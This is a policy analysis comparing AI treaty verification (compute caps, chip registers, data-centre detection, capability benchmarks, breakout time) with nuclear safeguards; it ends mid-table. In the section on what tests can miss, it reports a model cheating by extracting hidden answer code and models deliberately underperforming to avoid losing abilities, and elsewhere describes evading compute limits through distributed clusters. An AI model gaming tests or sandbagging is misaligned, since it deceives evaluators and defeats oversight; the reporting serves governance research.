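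In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. First, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Second, companies need to measure loss on the same text for their results to be comparable. OpenAI used its own program code, so outsiders cannot compare its results directly with those of a company that used different text. Third, a developer who wanted to stay within a limit could make a model look weaker by leaving out training data that resembled the test.

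The first published loss figures are hard to interpret. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the four years before. Methods may now be improving much faster, which would mean that every FLOP threshold is eroding faster too. The forum writer gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years and then caught up all at once. If so, the jump reflects one company's difficulties more than the state of the field. Loss figures from several companies on the same text would help to decide between the two explanations.

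### Training compute and the four tests

Training compute's main strength is that it can be measured. An inspector who can see the code, the data and the chips can count the FLOP during a run, and small errors hardly matter because the proposed limits are powers of ten. Inspectors can only count the runs they know about, however. They have a similar problem with uranium, but AI has no counterpart to the swipe test.

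No physical law fixes the relation between training compute and ability. The relation is quite regular for a given set of training methods, but methods improve, and a treaty has to outlast them. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore permit more capable models each year, even if everyone complied with it and its text never changed.

Training compute also lacks a clear gap between benign and dangerous use. A power company has no reason to buy uranium enriched above 5 percent, but AI companies' customers want the most capable model they can get for ordinary work such as programming. MIRI's treaty would allow exceptions for narrow systems such as self-driving cars and medical tools, and people could keep using existing models. MIRI acknowledges that a halt would still give up real benefits.

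The time left to act depends on when inspectors notice a violation. If a developer plans to use 10^25 FLOP under a cap of 10^24, the run crosses the line when it is a tenth done, and the rest may take weeks or months, during which inspectors on site could stop it. A finished model is harder to undo than enriched uranium, which can be diluted. Barnett's 2026 paper describes as unsolved the problem of proving that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

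## Computing hardware as the counterpart of centrifuges

An inspector cannot tell from a finished model how much computation went into it, but can count the chips in a building. Chips have serial numbers and usually stay where their owners install them, as centrifuges do, so several drafters want to limit hardware as well as training. According to GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, outsiders can detect and measure large amounts of computing power, and the few companies that supply it can withhold it from a buyer.

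### The proposed limits

Some proposed limits are numbers of chips, and others are speeds in FLOP/s. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so a speed of 10^20 FLOP/s takes about 100,000 H100s. The table converts the other limits in the same way, including those in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and those that Koopmanschap and Barten report from the plan by Miotti and colleagues. The last column assumes each H100 needs about one kilowatt.

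| Proposal | Limit | Number of H100s | Effect above the limit | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 16 | Registration and monitoring | 16 kW |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP/s | About 100 | Licence required | 0.1 MW |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s | About 1,000 | Reports and extra checks | 1 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^19 FLOP/s | About 10,000 | Forbidden | 10 MW |
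| Aguirre | 10^20 FLOP/s | About 100,000 | Forbidden | 100 MW |

Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, a company could own any number of chips, but any cluster larger than 16 would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. They chose 16 partly because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals would spend, and partly because smaller clusters are harder to find. Governments would have 120 days to gather the larger clusters and register the location, type and serial numbers of the chips. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction. This would prevent the kind of argument that Iran's residual uranium caused.

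Aguirre's cap of 10^20 operations a second limits how fast an AI system runs, not how many chips a company may own. He worries about systems that think many times faster than the people supervising them, so he would limit speed as well as training. The American executive order of 2023 used the same number as a reporting threshold. According to Ansari, cloud companies had to report clusters faster than this if the chips also had fast connections to one another.

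The JCPOA capped the number of IR-1 centrifuges, so it needed separate rules against better models. A limit in H100-equivalents avoids this problem because it automatically allows fewer chips as they get faster, but the drafter has to specify how to rate them. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or only 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The B200 is probably not ten times as fast at the same precision, so he seems to be counting less precise operations for the newer chip. Scher and colleagues avoid this inconsistency by multiplying speed by the number of bits in each operand, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision keeps the same rating.

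### Counting chips and tracking new ones

Iran could make centrifuges in workshops that inspectors no longer visited, and the IAEA lost count of the centrifuges after 2021. Advanced AI chips would be much harder for a state to make in secret. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the special memory that AI chips need. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. China is developing its own supply chain, but inspectors could still watch the factories and follow each new chip to its data centre.

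Once inspectors have a complete register of chips, they can also count them more exactly than they can measure uranium, because a data centre either has the chip with a given serial number or does not.

The difficulty is the number of chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, whereas Iran had about 19,500 centrifuges at its peak before the JCPOA. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China, while the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Companies also buy thousands of chips in the ordinary course of business, but few buyers have an innocent reason to want thousands of centrifuges.

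Barnett considers existing chips much harder to track than new ones. Smuggled chips may leave no sales records, and governments may refuse to let rivals inspect military data centres. A government that expects a treaty might also stockpile chips before it takes effect.

Most chips last only a few years, so if every new chip went straight into a monitored data centre, the number of usable unmonitored chips would shrink. But better training methods would make each one that remained more useful, so the tracking of new chips would have to start early.

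### Finding undeclared data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a facility could become before each kind of policy stopped working. They expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first as limits fall. They found that preventing forbidden use of monitored chips and bringing new chips under monitoring would get more expensive but remain possible.

This assessment of the search is based on published studies of data centres, cooling equipment and electricity use. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, almost all of which becomes heat, so it needs a large cooling plant. Such a plant is unusual on a building of that size and shape, and it shows up in satellite images. At a site with 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks much like that of a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 has no distinguishing features visible from outside.

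They conclude that outsiders can find most facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tries to hide them. If someone does, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They also estimate that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing, which sets a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound is ten times the size of a cluster that would reach Aguirre's speed cap.

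The 10,000 figure depends heavily on one test of a computer program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues independently judged that agencies could probably find sites of around 10,000 chips, that finding 1,000 was uncertain, and that finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. The figure will also change with technology. If newer chips are more energy-efficient, 10,000 H100-equivalents will need less power and cooling and will be harder to see.

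The cap from Miotti and colleagues, 10^19 FLOP/s, is close to the capacity of the smallest site that outsiders can reliably find, but the three triggers in the table are well below that size. Governments would have to enforce those triggers through sales records, inspections and whistleblowers, and could not count on satellites to find an owner who failed to register.

Large data centres are still easier to find than centrifuge plants. At the modern rate of about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, a plant that makes one weapon's worth of uranium a year would draw about 30 kilowatts on average, roughly the same as 30 H100s. A data centre at the 10-megawatt detection limit uses over 300 times as much. This helps inspectors only if a dangerous project needs many chips, and nobody knows how many it needs. They would have an advantage over uranium inspectors if it needed 100,000, but would lose it if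 better training methods reduced the number to 100.

The history of safeguards suggests that an AI treaty should address undeclared sites from the start. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the IAEA's original system concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, and governments greatly strengthened the system afterwards. An AI treaty that relied only on its register would have the same difficulty detecting undeclared sites.

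### What inspections might cost

Baker also roughly estimated the cost of inspecting the chips used for large-scale training and compared it with the IAEA's work in 2019 and 2020.

| Measure | IAEA safeguards | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly inspections | 2,900 | Roughly similar or fewer, for 100 to 1,000 large data centres |
| Items examined each year | 25,000 seals and about 140,000 other items | 58,000 to 580,000 chips |
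| Lost output, as a share of gross world product | 0.002% | 0.006% |

The number of chips comes from a sampling formula. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. If N is the number of registered chips, M the number that a violation would need, and p the desired chance of catching at least one of them, then:

Chips to examine = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

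Baker assumed 2.5 billion chips, far more than exist, and a 90 percent chance of detection. Detecting a violation that needed 100,000 chips would then take about 58,000 checks a year, and detecting one that needed 10,000 would take ten times as many. For the last row of the table, he assumed that each check would idle 100 chips for a day and that AI chips produced the entire output of the world economy. Both assumptions probably overstate the cost.

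Epoch AI counted 20.2 million chips. Inspectors would need only about 4,700 checks a year to detect a violation involving 10,000 of them, but about 465,000 if 100 chips were enough for a violation. The number of checks therefore rises as the number of chips needed for something dangerous falls, and sampling from the register cannot find chips that were never on it.

Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, governments could reduce the problems of verifying an AI treaty to a level they had already managed with nuclear weapons. That was a reasonable estimate in 2023, but it assumed that chips would contain reliable devices for recording their use. Three years later, there are still no such devices that a treaty could rely on.

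### Checking what the chips do

Ansari assessed 20 hardware measures by how close they are to practical use. He found that the measures a treaty most needs are the least developed:

- **Cloud companies' records** already show how many chips a customer uses and for how long. They do not cover chips that a company or government runs for itself.
- **Electricity meters** can show that a site is doing a great deal of computing. On their own they cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.
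- **Software that classifies workloads** has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but in tests where nobody was trying to mislead it.
- **Meters inside the chip** would count operations directly. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips had them.

Aguirre is more optimistic. He argues that chips are "far *more* manageable" than uranium because manufacturers can build controls into them, and that current chips have the hardware for a first version of these controls. A chip could refuse to connect to others that are not on an approved list. It could also prove roughly where it is by answering a signed message. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second would show that the chip was within 150 kilometres.

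Uranium has no equivalent of these controls, and the location check even rests on a physical law. But a control in a chip is useful only if the owner cannot remove or bypass it, and the owner may be a government with its own chip engineers. The controls in today's phones and chips are good evidence that the idea works against thieves and ordinary customers, but much weaker evidence that it would work against a state. Ansari suggests the more modest aim of making the device reveal tampering, as an IAEA seal does, even if it cannot prevent it.

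Until such devices are ready, Scher and colleagues would station inspectors in the data centres. The inspectors could measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors can reliably verify that chips are off, but customers would lose the service.

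Another difference is that an inspector who checks what a chip is doing may see medical records, trade secrets or military plans, while one who checks a centrifuge learns only about uranium. Baker thinks disclosing a data centre's location should be tolerable, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, but that checking the work inside would require new methods that protect privacy. GovAI adds that governments could use control over computing to restrict civil liberties.

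### What would play the part of the other caps

Even a perfect count of chips would not distinguish benign from dangerous use. Companies use the same chips to answer customers' questions and to train new models, and can switch between the two by changing the software. Counting centrifuges has the same limitation, which is why the JCPOA also capped enrichment level and stockpile.

For AI, a cap on training compute is the obvious counterpart of the cap on enrichment level. It would limit how chips are used, while the limits on the chips themselves would make large violations slower and easier to notice. Aguirre proposes making the cap harder to avoid by counting the computation that went into a larger model toward the total of any smaller model distilled from it. Analysts similarly credit enriched feed with the separative work already done on it, but an inspector would need the developer's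 records to apply Aguirre's rule.

A drafter could also restrict how operators connect their chips. Training a large model currently requires very fast links between chips, so Scher and colleagues would let inspectors limit those links in data centres that only serve customers. This resembles welding the pipes on Iran's research centrifuges, which worked because a centrifuge cannot deliver enriched uranium without an outlet. The limit on links depends on current training methods, and Barnett warns that researchers may learn to train dangerous models across many small clusters with slower connections.

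The stockpile cap is much harder to reproduce for AI. It covered uranium that Iran had already enriched, which a limit on centrifuges could not affect. The closest counterpart is the stock of trained models. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train an advanced model, but Barnett notes that a few chips can then run it. A limit on large clusters would therefore do little to stop someone from using an existing dangerous model. Iran could reduce its stockpile by shipping uranium to Russia, but a developer who hands over a model can keep a copy. The best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

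Two other proposals would limit stocks, one of chips and the other of permitted computation. Scher and colleagues would let governments cap the yearly production of AI chips, so that no state could build up a large reserve and then leave the treaty. This corresponds to the JCPOA's limits on making centrifuges. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, discuss licences that let a chip perform a set amount of computation before its owner must ask for more. They think manufacturers could introduce such licences within a year by updating existing chips' firmware, though splitting a large run across many chips could partly defeat the limit.

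Such licences could work somewhat like a stockpile cap, because the unused allowance is the computation a state could still perform after breaking the agreement. The allowances would have to be small. One day's allowance for 100,000 H100s at full speed is about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than eight times the cap that Scher and colleagues set for an entire training run. Licences would also not limit existing models. To limit those, a drafter would first have to decide which ones are dangerous, and counting chips does not measure what a model can do.

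## Measured ability, generality and autonomy as the line

A treaty could also limit what a model can do, which is closer to what people fear than FLOP or chips are. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, but people can test the model once it exists. A line based on test results would cover a dangerous model whether its developer used one huge training run, distillation, or a method nobody had thought of when governments signed the treaty.

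### Overall scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. Models usually get close to full marks within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and the benchmark then no longer separates them. The group's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by merging 41 benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a:

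Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Epoch AI fits C, D and a to all the known results at once. Two models can be compared without having been run on the same benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks.

Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number", and it is hard to tell what a point on the index means. GPT-5 mini has an ECI of 142. It scored 78 percent on a mock school mathematics competition and 19 percent on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. GPT-5 nano, three points lower on the index, scored 8 percent on FrontierMath.

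In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. Lee had earlier put GPT-6 Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Scores on such an index can change even if the model doesn't, because each new result alters the fit. The three-point difference equals about eleven weeks of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reported in September. A regulator would therefore have to freeze one version of the index, and that version would become less useful as its benchmarks did.

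A single overall score also hides differences between fields. Lee found GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it in software engineering. Uranium enriched to 60 percent has no comparable set of separate abilities. An AI model might have a modest overall score and still be exceptionally good at biology or at breaking into computers, and a limit based on the overall score would miss it.

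Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic criticism that AI has no scale on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. This matters a great deal for any rule about how fast ability is growing, but less for a simple limit, which only requires that the more capable model get the higher score.

### The length of task a model can finish

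METR's time horizon expresses ability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR pays experts to do each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. It runs the model six times on each task, using a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages its work step by step.
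3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve can be written as:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the horizon at 80 percent reliability is a quarter of h, so a legal limit would have to specify both the reliability and the task length.

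The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, and the model usually works several times faster than a person. The horizon is also an average. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Models have become too capable for the tasks used to measure them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of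 Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new task set are estimates, because few experts have spent weeks on a test task.

Even the older, measured times leave room for error, though METR treats each one as exact. The forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Time horizons are thus better for tracking progress than for fixing a model's exact position, which a legal limit requires, much as breakout time is better for comparing two proposals than for counting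 days.

The difficulty of a tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon also depends on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

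### Tests of specific dangers

AI companies use narrower lines in their safety frameworks. They promise stronger safeguards once a model can do a specific dangerous thing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, for example, set a "High" threshold for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Testers check for this ability with expert questions, practical tasks and trials that compare people working with and without the model. No formula determines whether the results meet the threshold, so the company has to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had passed a similar threshold.

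Tests of this kind need the fewest assumptions to connect a score with a danger. They become less useful, however, once a model gets a perfect score, which can show that the model has crossed a line but not how far beyond it the model is. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

There is already a dispute over whether AI has met one threshold for speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026) describes this threshold, from Anthropic's policy of July 2026, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. It is met when AI abilities are improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, plausibly because AI is automating the work. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

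She relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study she did not work on, by colleagues who had unusual access to the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, but the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. That range includes values above and below the threshold. The comparison also uses points on the ECI, and if Lewis is right that those points are not equal steps, "twice as fast" has no exact meaning.

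Outsiders cannot settle the matter by checking the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative so that other developers would not see confidential information. The IAEA also keeps companies' secrets, but it can tell governments the quantity that determines whether a state has complied.

### Scores compared with real work

Epoch AI tested its index against the work its staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how six models did on tasks from the organisation, with people grading the results against the standard it expects of employees. No model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on these tasks, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for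 first attempts and miss the most important findings.

One organisation's tasks are a small sample, so the 17 points may not carry over to other work. Still, a regulator who relied on the index would have treated the two models alike. The index draws on tests with easily marked answers, and much valuable or dangerous work has no such answers.

METR got a similar result when it asked models to design tests for its own research. According to Faisal, none of the designs was good enough to use, but Claude Opus 5.5 came close, and a year earlier every model had been clearly below the standard.

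The largest reported gap comes from the investor and writer Ramez Naam. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons predicted from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, the real tasks were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The predictions were 33 and 41 times longer. Converting ECI scores into horizons adds a source of error to Naam's predictions, and some of the tasks staff set may be impossible, an objection he discusses. But a 33-fold gap is too large for these problems to explain entirely, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

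### What a test can miss

Benchmarks can also understate ability, because a score depends on the instructions, tools and computation a model is given. METR tries several scaffolds on a small set of tasks before the main test, and then checks whether the model had enough computation to finish. Epoch AI lists some models with the effort setting in their names. A better scaffold or more inference can later let the same model do more than it did in the test, without new training.

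Cheating makes the result depend on the testers' judgement. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR found and scored runs with cheating, and METR believes the wording of the instructions can also change how often a model cheats. Counting these runs as failures makes sense when measuring honest programming, but for a limit on dangerous ability it could hide the skill that worries the regulator, because breaking into the test environment is a form of hacking.

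A model may also do badly on a test on purpose. In Apollo Research's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), several models read a document warning that a high score in arithmetic would lead developers to remove some of their abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two others then gave more wrong answers. The experiment was artificial and the models are now old, but a legal limit would similarly attach a restriction to a high score.

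The developer would have the same motive. Companies now compete for high scores, so testers can usually count on their help in getting a model to do its best. Under a cap, a company would benefit from a low score and could train the model to fail. Inspectors could fine-tune the model themselves to bring out hidden skills, but they would need access to its weights and the expertise to do this. Passing a test proves that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may still have an ability the testers did not find.

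### Separating tools from autonomous systems

Some drafters would distinguish AI systems by kind instead of by score. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre reads "AGI", usually short for artificial general intelligence, as autonomous general intelligence. He sees the danger in systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, because they could replace people and escape their control. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly intelligent, but it does one thing and takes no action. A self-driving car acts by itself, but only on the road.

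His rules get stricter as a system becomes strong in more of these properties. A system strong in only one would face rules that depend on its use. If it were strong in two, its developer would have to register it and submit to independent audits. If it were strong in all three, the developer would need government approval before training it, and would then have to show that the risk of serious harm stayed below a set level. His compute caps would also apply. The campaign site Keep the Future Human states the aim more simply, saying such systems "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure".

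Aguirre's proposal is meant to create a gap like the one between 5 and 90 percent enrichment for uranium. If people can get most of the benefits of AI from tools that lack at least one of the three properties, they would lose little from a ban on combining all three. This is harder to believe in 2026 than it was in early 2025. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra as a system that can fill in forms, organise a calendar, do research online, and install and test software on its own. Ordinary customers are already paying for at least a moderate degree of the combination Aguirre wants to restrict.

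Autonomy is also easy to add. A model that only answers questions becomes an agent when someone connects it to a scaffold that carries out its answers and returns the results to the model. A competent programmer could do this in an afternoon, even after an inspector had certified the model as a tool.

Aguirre's tiers depend on whether a system is "strong" in each property, so a regulator would need a way to measure each property. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to measure generality. It compares a model with a well-educated adult in ten areas taken from a theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, memory and speed. Each area contributes up to 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 about 57 percent, and neither scored anything for storing new long-term memories.

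The ten-area profile is useful because it shows where a model is weak, but the total would make a poor legal line. The equal weights are a convention, and nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at any particular total. Because each area contributes at most 10 percent, a model far better than any human at mathematics or programming gets no extra credit. A model with no long-term memory could score no higher than 90 percent, but it could still be extremely dangerous.

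For goal-directedness, which is related to autonomy, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a formula in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal:

Goal-directedness = average of [log₂ P(action) − log₂(1/n)]

P is the probability the observer gives to the action the system actually takes, and n is the number of actions available. The observer assumes the system pursues its goal with whatever degree of consistency best predicts its actions. Suppose a system has four possible actions at each step. It scores 2 bits per action if it always takes the one that best serves the goal, and zero if it chooses at random.

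The formula defines "pursuing a goal" exactly, but a regulator could not use it yet. The observer has to propose the goal and work out the best way to reach it, which is feasible in the small artificial worlds where the team tested the method but not for a model with internet access. The score also does not measure danger, since a thermostat that always switches correctly between on and off gets the highest score possible with two actions.

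### Whether a treaty could use such a line

One argument for limiting ability rather than compute is that a fixed compute cap permits more capable models each year, whereas an error in measuring a time horizon does not grow in the same way. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a measurement that is wrong by a factor of 2.3 puts the line about four months too early or too late. A regulator could reasonably prefer this rough measure of the danger to a precise measure of compute.

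But this comparison assumes that, apart from that one error, the horizon measures the danger accurately. By the same arithmetic, Naam's 33-fold gap would equal about eighteen months. A regulator could correct for a constant gap, but Naam finds that this one is widening.

Ability falls furthest short of uranium enrichment in how consistently it can be measured. Two laboratories that analyse the same uranium sample should get the same enrichment level within a small known error, but teams that test the same AI model with different scaffolds can get different results and both be right. A treaty could reduce the disagreement by naming one testing body and fixing its tasks, tools and budget. That body would have to keep the tasks secret so that nobody could train a model on them, and replace them as models improved while keeping scores comparable over time.

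AI has no physical floor like uranium's 5 or 6 percent. A test of a specific dangerous skill needs such a floor least, because the test resembles the harm itself. There is also no natural gap between benign and dangerous ability, since the same skill can find a flaw in a program for an owner who wants to repair it or for an attacker. This is a good reason to attach duties to an ability line, such as better security and checks on customers, before using it to ban models outright.

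The last difficulty is that a system can be tested only after someone has built it. A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and by then the developer may have used the model internally or thieves may have stolen it. Testing during training helps. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a new assessment whenever a model's effective compute, which counts better methods as extra compute, had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements. The result determined what the company had to do next.

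A drafter can also set the line well below the level that seems dangerous. A limit at a quarter of the dangerous horizon would leave two doublings, or about seven months at the latest rate. But a measurement error of a factor of 2.3 could use up more than four of those months.

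## Computing a breakout time for an AI agreement

Negotiators with Iran worked out their warning time by dividing the work left by the speed of the machines. A drafter can do the same sum for AI in four steps:

1. Fix the forbidden training run, in FLOP.
2. Count the chips the state could use for it.
3. Divide the run by the chips' combined useful speed.
4. Add the time needed to gather the chips, the data and the staff.

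In one line:

Breakout time = FLOP in the run / (number of chips × useful FLOP/s per chip) + set-up time

An H100 spends much of a large training run waiting for data. At 40 percent of its maximum 16-bit speed, it performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 chips would finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, and 16 chips would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about five years. Better training methods shorten both times.

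| Run and chips | Time today | In two years, if the compute needed falls 3 times a year | In two years, if it falls 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, 10,000 chips | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP, 16 chips | 5 years | 7 months | 18 days |
| 10^24 FLOP, 100,000 chips | 7 hours | 46 minutes | 4 minutes |

Scher and colleagues estimate two years for the sixteen chips instead of five, because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and chips that do useful work half the time. An agreement would have to settle these assumptions, as the Iran negotiators settled the rating of the IR-1, but different choices change the answer by a factor of only two or three.

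Better training methods could also shorten the five-year breakout time. If methods improve threefold a year and anyone can use them, the owner of sixteen chips would finish sooner by waiting to start. After waiting a year and a half, the owner could train an equally capable model in eleven months, finishing about two and a half years from now. If methods improve tenfold a year, the best plan takes a year and a half, including the wait. A long breakout time therefore depends on restricting research as well as chips.

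### Time to gather chips, data and staff

For a state that already runs a large data centre, the set-up time could be close to zero. Most proposed agreements would leave chips in place so people could keep using existing models. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) call the result a "compute overhang", meaning that governments could redirect all those chips to forbidden work at once if the agreement collapsed.

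Scher and colleagues raise this objection to their own treaty. They write that breakout using existing chips might happen too quickly for other governments to stop it, but might take a decade or more if the world had dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them. They chose the more permissive version to preserve the benefits of current AI, and they rely on verification and the will to enforce the treaty to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

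A state without a suitable data centre would need longer, because it would have to build one first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figures, in which the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took around four months and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows 12 months. Both are much longer than the 29-day run, so construction would take up most of the breakout time, much as preparation took up most of Iran's final week.

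Staff could also be a bottleneck for a newcomer. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and they quote the head of one laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget. Barnett thinks other governments might notice if a state recruited such people into a secret project. A company that has already trained a large model has the staff and the data, so neither would delay it much.

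The number of chips may also be wrong. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes an evader who collects thousands of chips in small groups, each below the reporting limit. Ten thousand H100s could be split into 625 groups of sixteen. Slow connections between the groups would reduce the useful speed by an amount that depends on training methods, which are still improving.

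### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Rival governments also care about their position relative to each other. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models this with two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, that agree to pause. Gan examines how long the leader would have to respond if the follower secretly started again.

In the base case, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. About four fifths of its progress at first comes from learning what the leader has already done, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. With constant research speed, the relation is:

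Catch-up time / original lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

Here u is the follower's initial progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research. When u is 4, the ratio is about 2.

During the pause neither country trains better models, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months and that this doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that breaks the agreement later therefore needs less time to catch up, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed. Its catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors who take ten months to detect cheating would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but more than a month late if it began a year later.

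Gan then asks whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring. On his scale, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from an undetected breakout. Let m be the average number of discoveries a month that monitoring would make if someone cheated, and w the window in months. The chance that nobody discovers the breakout in time is e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay if:

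1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5

This requires mw to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so m can be at most 0.056. The window, w, must therefore be at least 6.9 months. It falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause, after which the monitoring needed would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

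| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
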